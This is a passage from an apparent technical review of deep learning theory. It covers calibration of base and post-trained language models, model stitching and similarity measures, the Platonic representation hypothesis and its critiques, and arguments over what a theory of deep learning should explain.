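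Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion weights, were well calibrated when they gave short or sentence-length answers. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with scale, but they measured the probabilities of single tokens.

The table shows the range of calibration errors on OpenMathInstruct for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The measure is a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that replaces bins with smooth weighting.

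| Style of answer | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.017–0.030 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Full sentence | 0.017–0.031 | 0.49–0.51 |
| Chain of thought | 0.20–0.23 | 0.10–0.15 |

The errors of 0.94 and 0.95 may be based on unrepresentative replies. Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length when the prompt called for a single word, and the researchers discarded those longer replies. But the post-trained models were also badly calibrated when they answered in sentences.

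With chain of thought, post-trained models were overconfident on GSM8K, while base models were underconfident. When a base model works through one of these problems 50 times, the most common answer may appear in only 60% of the replies and still nearly always be right. Chain of thought therefore breaks calibration partly because voting makes the final answer more reliable than any single reply. This kind of miscalibration would matter little to someone who uses the most common answer.

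A comparison of three related models better isolates the effect of post-training. The first is Mistral-7B, the second is a version fine-tuned on example replies with cross-entropy, and the third is a version that then also went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two, both trained with a proper loss, were better calibrated. This suggests that the change of objective caused the miscalibration, not instruction tuning in general, although the comparison covers only one family of models.

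To test the mechanism, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's distribution of final answers to GSM8K questions from the question alone. The add-on had few new weights, so it could succeed only if the prediction was easy for the model. Where it predicted the answers well, the original model was well calibrated. Prediction errors were largest for chain of thought and for the smallest model's sentence answers, and both were also badly calibrated. The test is valuable because the add-on never used the correct answers, but it covered only one model family and one dataset.

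### Why rewarding correct answers need not preserve calibration

Suppose a model has no way to tell which of two answers is right, except that on questions of this kind the first is right 70% of the time. Let $q$ be the probability that it gives the first answer. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so its expected value is lowest at $q = 0.7$. Now suppose that reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

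$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The calibrated model earns 0.58 on average, and a model that always gives the first answer earns 0.70. Training therefore favours the second model. All of its 50 sampled replies would agree, so its measured confidence would be 100% and its accuracy 70%.

This reward doesn't train the model to keep its less likely answers in proportion. Many training recipes add a penalty for moving away from the base model, which weakens the pull towards $q = 1$ without removing it. This doesn't mean that every post-trained model must be overconfident. A model that is right about nearly everything has little room to be overconfident. Training may also stop long before $q$ reaches 1. In the Apple experiments, some post-trained models were underconfident when they reasoned through GSM8K problems.

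The problem comes from the reward, so a different reward could avoid it. For example, a model could state a probability with its answer and receive a reward based on the Brier score of that probability. Because the Brier score is a proper loss, the model would do best, for a given answer, by stating the true chance of being right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* lists other approaches, including temperature scaling for language models, extra penalties during fine-tuning and separate probes that predict whether an answer is correct. Leng and colleagues changed the rewards used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Xiao and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method to restore calibration after post-training.

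### Language models and classifiers compared

All the base language models in the Apple study were well calibrated when they answered directly, while the calibration of image classifiers has varied from one generation to the next. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers decide when to stop training. Language model developers watch the test loss and stop before it rises, whereas classifier developers care about the error rate and often continue while the test loss gets worse, as in Guo's ResNet. The language models' good calibration also fits Carrell's account, since a model trained for about one pass over its text should have a small generalization gap.

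The explanation applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the most common answer in the pretraining text is often wrong. A model that matches how often people give each answer is calibrated as a predictor of text but will be overconfident about the facts.

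Sampling 50 replies to every question also takes a lot of compute, and the results may not apply to the confidence a model expresses in words, which the study didn't measure. Most people use post-trained models, often with chain-of-thought reasoning, and the theory doesn't guarantee that these are calibrated.

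## Comparisons of what networks represent inside

Transfer scores measure how well a representation works for one new task at a time. A representation might also be good because other well-trained networks can use it, because it places similar things close together, or because it keeps concepts separate enough that an engineer can change one without affecting the rest. A network can meet one of these standards and fail another.

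### Model stitching

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe two extreme possibilities for image classifiers with the same architecture and about the same accuracy. In the "snowflakes" scenario, two such networks have completely incompatible internal representations. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks have much the same representations. They tested which scenario is closer to the truth using model stitching, a method that Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015.

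To stitch networks $A$ and $B$ at layer $\ell$, take the first $\ell$ layers of $B$ and the layers of $A$ above $\ell$, and freeze all their weights. Put one small trainable layer between them. In a convolutional network, this is a linear map applied separately at each position in the image, so it can recombine $B$'s features but can't compute much by itself. Train only this layer on $A$'s task, then measure the stitched network's test error. The stitching penalty is

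$$\min_{s}\, \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\le \ell}) - \mathcal{L}(A)$$

where $s$ is the stitching layer and $\mathcal{L}$ the test error. If $A$ has an error of 5% and the stitched network 7%, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A negative penalty means that $A$'s upper layers work better with $B$'s lower layers than with their own.

The stitching layer must be too weak to learn the task itself. To check this, Bansal and colleagues stitched the lower layers of an untrained network to the upper layers of a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. Retraining all the upper layers would be a worse test because it can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

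On CIFAR-10, two networks that differed in their starting weights had a penalty of at most about 3 points at every layer. This held for several ResNets, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer, and the result was similar when the two networks trained on separate sets of images. On ImageNet, the penalty was at most about 5 points between a ResNet-50 trained on labels and others that had learned all but their last layer without labels. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 only to tell animals from objects, or with half their labels random, had lower halves as good as those of an ordinary network, but networks trained with entirely random labels did not.

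Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another. A network trained on 10,000 images improved when its lower layers were replaced with those of a network trained on 25,000. Lower layers from wider networks, or from networks trained for longer, also helped. In each case, the weaker network's upper layers could use the features that the better network had learned.

These results favour the Anna Karenina scenario, at least for image classifiers of the same architecture. They also go further than the identifiability theorems, which cover only the last hidden layer at an exact minimum of the loss. But the penalty is measured on a single task, so it can miss differences that don't affect that task. For example, the two cat-and-dog networks that differ only in an unused "indoors" unit would stitch together with no penalty in either direction.

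### Similarity measures

Similarity measures need no extra training on a task. Researchers run both networks on the same $n$ inputs and compare the geometry of the two sets of activations. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold these activations, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

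where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if no feature in one correlates with any feature in the other.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input, it lists the $k$ inputs with the most similar activations in each network and computes the fraction that the two lists share. The overlap is the average of this fraction over all inputs.

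The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose three networks each compute a single feature for six pictures:

| Picture | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Dog A | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Dog B | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Truck A | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Truck B | 9 | 5 | 11 |

Networks 1 and 2 pair the pictures identically but put the pairs in a different order. Their overlap with $k = 1$ is 1, but their CKA, which for a single feature is the squared correlation, is only 0.26. Network 3 has the same order as network 1, so their CKA is 0.92. But Cat B's nearest neighbour is now Dog A, Dog B's is Truck A, and the overlap between networks 1 and 3 is 0.33.

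CKA and stitching can also give conflicting results. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without labels, CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. This is possibly because CKA depends on every feature, useful or not. Adding 1,000 random features to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching layer can filter them out.

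### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT, 2024) proposes that the similarity extends across different kinds of data, such as images and text. It argues that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, with images and text corresponding to the shadows.

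The first comparison covered 78 vision models. It measured how similar two models' representations were by how much each photograph's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between them, in a set of 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of 19 transfer tasks had more similar representations, while the weak models differed both from each other and from the strong ones.

To compare vision with language, the researchers gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other, measured how much the neighbours of each image overlapped with those of its caption, and kept the highest value. Language models that were better at predicting text had neighbours that matched those of the vision models more closely. Language models closer to one vision model, DINOv2, also did better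 on common-sense and mathematics questions.

The highest overlap was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that a caption's ten nearest neighbours and its image's ten nearest neighbours had 1.6 items in common on average. Chance would give $10/1023$, or about 0.01, which is 0.1 items. The agreement is therefore well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Part of the gap must come from missing information, since a short caption omits most of what is in a picture, and more detailed captions raised the overlap.

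The paper gives three possible causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And if training tends to find simple solutions, large networks should settle on similar ones.

A small theory adds a candidate for the common endpoint. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that events $a$ and $b$ occur close together, and define their pointwise mutual information as

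$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If two events each occur 5% of the time and occur together 1% of the time, $K$ is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Under ideal conditions, some contrastive methods learn vectors whose inner products equal $K$ plus a constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, events would occur together equally often in pictures and text, so both models would learn the same inner products. Real pictures and captions don't correspond this exactly.

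### Corrections for width and depth

Larger models can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons, one of which is width. When a model has many features and the test has few inputs, unrelated features correlate by accident, so the CKA of two unrelated representations rises roughly with the number of features divided by the number of inputs. That ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 in their replication of the vision–language comparison. The chance level of neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, so it does not depend on width.

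The second reason is depth. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. Keeping only the highest score favours the deeper models, because with more pairs, there are more chances for one to score high by chance.

Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show how high the score goes by luck. If $\tau$ is the score that luck exceeds only 5% of the time, a raw score $s$ becomes

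$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

For instance, with $\tau = 0.02$, a raw overlap of 0.16 becomes 0.14. The table shows how closely each measure tracked the language models' ability before and after this correction, over 204 pairs of models. Procrustes distance measures the mismatch that remains after the best rotation.

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
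|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After correction, better models were more similar in which items they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Video models showed the same pattern. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. Huh and colleagues had already seen only a weak trend with CKA, which they considered too strict because it also counts the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

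Later papers disagree about how far representations converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that relations between items converge globally as well as locally, and that agreement weakens at both scales when the similarities must match more exactly. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute such conflicts to tests that require different kinds of match, and arrange these criteria in a single mathematical lattice. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer language models continue the original trend if the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

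Greater ability may not be the main cause of the trend. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of the data from another. A text encoder of this kind with 109 million weights matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. This suggests that the training objective can matter more for alignment than scale does.

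All these measures are correlational, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) includes an intervention. For each word, it finds the direction in a model's activations that most increases the tendency to output that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps these directions from a language model to a vision model. The researchers took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the activations for one region of an image in a model that handles both images and text. That model then named a different object in the region. The match is more global than the one Gröger and colleagues found, but it is between directions that change the output, whereas they compared activations for whole images and captions.

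### Structure in the training text

Separately trained language models also share more specific patterns. The vectors for the months form a circle, those for historical years form a curve, and a linear probe can read a city's latitude and longitude from its vector. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derive these patterns from how often words appear near each other.

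Their theory covers word embeddings, a simple kind of language model that gives each word one vector. Such a model learns the main eigenvectors of a table $M$. The entry for two words in $M$ is approximately their pointwise mutual information, which Huh and colleagues' theory also uses. If the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the eigenvectors are sines and cosines, which place the months on a circle.

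The four seasons make a smaller example. Let the entry be 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 with a neighbouring season and 0.2 with the opposite one:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

One eigenvector is constant, so it doesn't separate the seasons. The next two, $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, -1)$, both have eigenvalue 0.8, and the last has only 0.2. With the two middle eigenvectors as coordinates, spring is at $(1, 0)$, summer at $(0, 1)$, autumn at $(-1, 0)$ and winter at $(0, -1)$. These are the corners of a square, in the order of the year. Any two models that learn from this table will produce the same square, up to a rotation.

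The predicted curves closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of large language models, although the proofs don't cover those activations. The circle also remained when the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words, such as "snow", also depend on the time of year. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry.

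On this account, language models agree about the months because they learn from text with the same statistics. Karkada and colleagues don't measure agreement between language and vision, but Huh and colleagues found suggestive evidence of it for colours. They arranged colours by how often they occur together in nearby pixels of CIFAR-10 photographs. The arrangement roughly matched the one in language models, and both resembled human judgements of which colours look alike. However, shared statistics can be inaccurate, so models can also converge on a common misconception.

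### Two networks that draw the same skull

Even if networks converge on a common representation, it could be badly organized. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues this using two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each hidden unit's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so the internals are easy to inspect.

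The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose the most interesting of 15 pictures as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that drew them to make the next 15. Nobody had set out to draw a skull, and its ancestors were first symmetric shapes and then faces. The researchers rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing its output. They then gave a copy of this architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent until its picture looked identical to the evolved one.

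Left–right symmetry appears in the evolved network's early layers, and separate units correspond to the mouth, eyes and overall outline. The trained network's hidden units show irregular patches, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing any single weight in the trained network distorted the picture without any clear meaning.

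Kumar, Clune and colleagues call the second kind of organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, the symmetry, separately in several places, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. The researchers hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, even in large models, and that they make it harder to learn new things or generalize where data are scarce.

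The two skull networks are a stronger counterexample than the hand-built networks in the theory of transfer, because both came from real searches and their outputs match on every possible input. They show that good outputs don't guarantee an orderly representation. They are much weaker evidence about large models. The trained network saw every pixel it had to draw, so it gained nothing by computing the symmetry once and using it twice. The paper analyses only two other pictures in similar depth. People also chose the evolved pictures, and their taste for symmetry may have shaped the network as much as the lack of an objective did. In an older experiment, though, the same evolutionary algorithm built larger networks when it had to reproduce a given picture, which suggests that the objective does matter.

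The difference between the networks remained when the researchers recombined the units along their main directions of variation and when they changed all the weights along random directions. They ran these checks because viewing units one at a time could make the trained network look disordered even if some combination of its units was orderly.

A more serious objection is that more data might change the result. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might do better to learn symmetry once. This also follows from Huh and colleagues' argument that fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few. Kumar, Clune and colleagues accept this possibility and propose training networks on two skulls, then four, then many more. They also note that better performance alone wouldn't show whether this had happened, because the trained network's skull image is already perfect.

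The paper's examples from language models are mixed. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Such failures show that a model doesn't apply a skill everywhere, but not that it contains several copies of the skill, since a single adding procedure that sometimes receives a wrong number would make the same mistake. Two studies the paper cites are more relevant because they examine models' internals. One found that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules, and the other found that a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by rough estimation. Unlike the skull experiment, neither study compares its model with a better-organized one that gives the same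 answers.

### Shared features and shared shortcuts

Like agreement rates, stitching and similarity scores can't detect a fault that all the networks share, such as identifying cows by the grass behind them.

Stitching can succeed when the networks use different features. Suppose network $B$ detects grass, network $A$ detects the shape of a cow, and every cow in the data stands on grass. The stitching layer can feed $B$'s grass signal into the part of $A$ that normally receives its cow-shape signal. The stitching penalty is zero on this data, but the stitched network fails on a cow standing on sand, which $A$ classifies correctly.

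*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a related problem in language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The models' representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained models had a higher CKA with each other (0.864) than trained ones did (0.612). Random layers can score high because they still tend to give similar activations to similar inputs. Shuffling the inputs doesn't correct for this, since the similarity comes from processing the same text. Researchers therefore also need untrained networks as a baseline.

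*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds to inferring from similar internal representations that networks share a model of reality, and suggests studying how a network uses its representations in tasks. The intervention with rotated word vectors partly does this. If a classifier may be relying on grass to recognize cows, testing it on a few photographs of cows on sand would reveal more about whether it does than any similarity score computed on photographs of cows in fields.

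## Arguments over which properties a theory should explain

Researchers who accept most of these measurements still disagree about what a theory of deep learning should explain. Some would start by explaining why test loss is small. Others think statisticians already understand test loss well enough, or that it is the wrong target for language models.

### Test loss first

Classical learning theory put test loss first, and there is a good case for keeping it there. Given a data distribution and a loss function, test loss is a single number, and the same definition works for translation and image classification. Even Simon and colleagues, who want a much broader theory, call it the most important measurement of any machine learning system.

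Test loss also follows empirical neural scaling laws. Within a family of architectures, it falls as a power of the network's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation. If the exponent for size were 0.1, each doubling of the network would lower the loss by about 7%. This regularity suggests a simple cause, but nobody can yet calculate the exponents in advance for realistic networks and data.

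The hope that other properties will follow from test loss has some mathematical support. If $p$ is the true distribution of texts and $q$ is the model's, the expected cross-entropy is

$$L(q) = H(p) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

where $H(p)$ is the unpredictability of the text itself and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If every possible text has some chance of occurring, the divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Only one distribution then has the lowest loss. A theory that explained how a model reaches it would also explain the model's calibration and its answers to any prompt.

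Opponents reply that real models only come close to this minimum, so they can still differ in ways that matter. The loss also does not fully determine the hidden layers, and networks with matching accuracy have differed widely in transfer and in their errors on shifted data.

### What is peculiar to deep networks

Wilson agrees that small test loss needs an explanation but thinks most of that explanation existed before deep learning. In answer to the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper on random labels, he writes that understanding deep learning doesn't require rethinking generalization, "and it never did". His main evidence is that much simpler models show the same supposedly strange behaviour.

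One of Wilson's examples comes from a standard 2006 textbook, in which Christopher Bishop compares polynomials by their marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the training data before it is fitted to them. Polynomials of intermediate degree score best. Wilson attributes this to the prior, which treats all the coefficients alike, rather than to a general tendency of large models to overfit. In 2000, Rasmussen and Ghahramani had already shown that large models can score best if the prior makes smaller coefficients more likely on the higher-order terms.

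Wilson's soft inductive biases can also replace rules built into an architecture. Convolutional networks are designed so that moving an object in a picture moves their features by the same amount, but the way their layers sample the image partly disrupts this property. Vision transformers have no such constraint, yet after training they can have the property more strongly than convolutional networks do.

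Wilson argues that deep networks stand out in other ways. They learn their own representations, one kind of model can serve many different tasks, and separately trained networks often show mode connectivity, meaning that a path of low loss joins their weights. On this view, a theory of deep learning in particular should give these features more attention.

But showing that a linear model behaves the same way doesn't explain how a deep network does so. Simon and colleagues accept that deep networks prefer simple functions, but reply that theorists still need to work out how training produces this preference. It is also doubtful that a theory should explain only the properties that distinguish deep networks from other models. Decision trees can be calibrated too, and random forests lie on the same accuracy line as deep networks, but users of deep networks still need to know when to expect either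 property.

### Three cases against test loss

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues argue in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) that a theory of language models should explain more than low test loss. Theorists once asked why training finds a network with a small test loss among the many that fit the training data. Reizinger and colleagues think a similar question now arises about models with the lowest possible test loss, because there can be many of them and only some have the abilities people want. They call this the saturation regime, a term they take from Liu and colleagues.

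The simplest case Reizinger and colleagues consider is an artificial language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. All sentences obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data, and a model can complete it in any way without changing its loss. If the model adds bb, the result still follows the first rule. Reizinger and colleagues call this rule extrapolation.

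They trained a transformer on this language and gave it eight-letter prompts that can't begin a grammatical sentence. Over 20 runs, an average of 43.7% of its completions followed the first rule, while those of untrained transformers never did. They also used an additional loss to train one version to extrapolate the rule and another to break it. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates. The test loss therefore can't explain the 43.7%, which the researchers attribute to inductive bias.

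The second case concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. For example, a model might see several English words with their French translations and then translate the next word. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor can do this for text from a certain mixture of hidden Markov models if the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues prove that another predictor can come arbitrarily close to the ideal one in KL divergence and still give the wrong answer.

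To build such a predictor, copy the ideal one but swap its two highest probabilities for the answer after prompts of this form. If a fraction $\pi$ of texts contain such a prompt, and the two probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the swap raises the expected loss by

$$\pi\,(p_1 - p_2)\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

If one text in a million is of this kind and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, test loss increases by about 0.0000008 nats per text. No practical measurement would detect this increase, yet the altered predictor's top answer to these prompts is always wrong. Prompts with more examples are rarer, so the increase shrinks towards zero as examples are added.

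In the last case, two networks compute the same function but respond differently to fine-tuning. Suppose each network multiplies its input by a weight $b$ and then by a weight $v$. One has $v = b = 1$ and the other has $v = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, so both return the input unchanged. A small step of gradient descent changes the product $vb$ in proportion to $v^2 + b^2$, which is 2 in the first network and about 100 in the second. The same fine-tuning step changes the second network's output about 50 times as much. Reizinger and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' comparison of transformers with equal pretraining loss as evidence from trained models.

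These cases prove that a bad model can have a low loss, but not that ordinary training produces such models. The altered in-context learner is a mathematical construction, and the proof uses a different one for each prompt length. Reizinger and colleagues leave open how much adversarial data it would take to suppress in-context learning in a real model. If training rarely produces such models, test loss may still predict abilities well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that it often does so among models with the same pretraining text, though the BERT runs that differed only in their random seed are a counterexample.

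It is also unclear what should replace test loss. Nothing in the training data shows that a model given abaa ought to keep the letters balanced, so a person has to decide which rule matters. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask how to define "outside the training distribution" for language tasks. In the meantime, they recommend experiments on artificial grammars, where researchers know all the rules. They also suggest measuring compositional generalization, such as whether a model that can interpret "black" and "cat" can also interpret "black cat".

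### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want a theory modelled on physics, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from the equations of training and predict coarse statistics, such as a network's loss, without tracking every weight. They want it to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Comprehensive" means that a single account should cover the training process, hidden representations and final weights. "Humble" means that theorists should state where the theory stops working.

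One of their examples concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. When a typical network trains by gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, its sharpness rises and then levels off near $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.01$, it levels off near 200. To see why this value is special, consider a valley with constant curvature $\lambda$. If the weights are a distance $x_t$ from the bottom, one step takes them to

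$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x_t$$

At a curvature of 150, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −0.5, so the weights settle there. At 250 the factor is −1.5, and each step overshoots by more than the last. In a real network the curvature varies from place to place, and these growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. Theorists can now predict this behaviour closely, but for realistic networks they still can't explain quantitatively why the sharpness rises in the first place.

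A more practical result is the maximal update parameterization, or µP, a set of rules for changing the learning rate and starting weights as a network gets wider. With these rules, engineers can tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

The programme's ten open directions cover some properties better than others. One is to predict the exponents of scaling laws, which concern test loss. Another is to determine whether training minimizes some measure of a function's complexity, which would help explain generalization. Two are about representations, namely how to define a network's features and in what sense differently trained models learn similar ones. None of the ten mentions calibration, distribution shift or fine-tuning.

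The method doesn't require this omission. Expected calibration error is a coarse statistic of the kind the programme is meant to predict, and the line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift is a simple empirical law. A theory of natural data, another of the ten directions, might help with both. The experiments on CLIP suggest that predicting accuracy on sketches requires knowing whether the training set contained sketches.

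### Critics of learning mechanics

*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, describes the paper as more of a manifesto than a neutral assessment. The reviewer sees a stronger case that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful, and thinks most of the research so far explains phenomena that people already knew about. The reviewer counts µP as the notable exception but adds that engineers could also derive such rules from experiments or toy models.

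The reviewer also considers the programme too narrow for the paper's title. The programme doesn't try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, as mechanistic interpretability does. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and they think all three are necessary. They expect progress towards a theory of large language models to be slow, but hope that theories of smaller parts, such as the learning rate, will be useful in the meantime.

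In the comments, one reader argued that theorists have been studying the wrong thing. If sophisticated theories of learning explain so little about leading language models, the important complexity may lie in the data. The reader compared this with physics, where almost anything can behave like a gas, but the strength of a piece of material depends on its particular structure. A theory of data would have to explain, for example, why writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine. The reader conceded that nobody knows how to derive this from the three tasks' loss functions alone.

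The reviewer gave three answers:

- Theory was already sophisticated in 2016, and the random-label experiment had shown even then that it must consider what a network is learning. The failure of more recent theory therefore adds little evidence.
- Simple models have been more productive than elaborate mathematics. Toy models of how networks pack many features into few units led to interpretability tools that at least one leading AI company uses in production.
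- If theories of learning have been useless in practice, there is no obvious reason to expect more from a theory of data. Generalization also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset.

The experiments support the last point, since CLIP's accuracy on renditions depended on its training data, and the harm from identifying pixels in contrastive learning depended on the architecture. Simon and colleagues also answer that the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from data.

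Another dispute is about which simplified networks theorists should study. In the neural tangent kernel limit, networks are so wide that their hidden features barely change during training. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that theorems for this setting may explain why training converges without explaining how features develop. A commenter on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* argued that mean-field theory, a different approach to wide networks, avoids the kernel theory's poor generalization. Another participant became slightly more positive about deep learning theory after discussing this and reading more of the papers that Simon and colleagues cite.

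### Several theories

Barak strongly suspects that no complete theory of deep learning exists. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, he argues that researchers understand different aspects of deep learning best from different points of view. To show how badly a single view can fail, he cites Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, who in 1992 used the statistical trade-off between bias and variance to argue that general-purpose neural networks would be inadequate for hard problems of perception. They thought engineers would have to build in the important features by hand, but later networks learned those features from data.

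Barak also warns that a model can predict accurately without explaining what it predicts. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the planets was more accurate than Copernicus's first Sun-centred model, but Kepler refined Copernicus's simpler model, and Newton eventually explained it. By the same reasoning, a formula that predicts a classifier's accuracy on new photographs might be useful without explaining why the classifier works.

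This history also offers an argument against many theories, since Newton explained both the planets and falling objects on Earth with one law of gravity. Another weakness of separate theories is that the properties of networks interact. Longer training can reduce a classifier's errors while making its confidence less reliable, and someone who studied only one of these effects would miss the conflict. Zhao takes a middle position and treats deep learning theory as a family of partly overlapping programmes, each with its own assumptions.

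### Four tests for each property

Some properties may be better targets for a theory than others, and four tests help to compare them. First, the property should have a definition that doesn't name a particular benchmark, so that a theory doesn't explain only that benchmark. Second, it should appear reliably, or there is no regularity to explain. Third, the training objective shouldn't already imply it, or little remains to be explained. Finally, it should sometimes vary separately from other properties, because one explanation may cover two properties that always vary together.

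| Property | Definable without a benchmark? | Appears reliably? | Implied by the objective? | Varies separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test loss | Yes | Usually, on natural data | Nearly, in a single pass over the data | Yes |
| Useful representations and transfer | Only for a stated family of tasks | Often, for related tasks | No | Yes |
| Accuracy under shift | Only for a stated kind of shift | For some shifts | No | Partly |
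| Calibration | Yes | In some kinds of model | Only at an ideal minimum | Yes |

Small test loss does well on the first two tests, but the result of the third depends on the network. An image classifier can fit its training set and still fail on new images, so its success on them needs an explanation. For a language model trained in a single pass, the more interesting questions are why gradient descent gets the loss so low and why the loss follows scaling laws.

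Calibration has a clear definition, and it is the clearest example of a property that can vary separately from accuracy, because temperature scaling changes it without changing any answers. Not all networks are well calibrated, so a theory has to explain why base language models are when they answer directly, while many post-trained models and older image classifiers are not.

Transfer is harder to define in general, because for any detail the network discards, someone can invent a task that depends on it. Tripuraneni and colleagues avoided this problem by considering only tasks that share a set of features. A theory could then predict which features the network keeps during training, and therefore which tasks will benefit from transfer.

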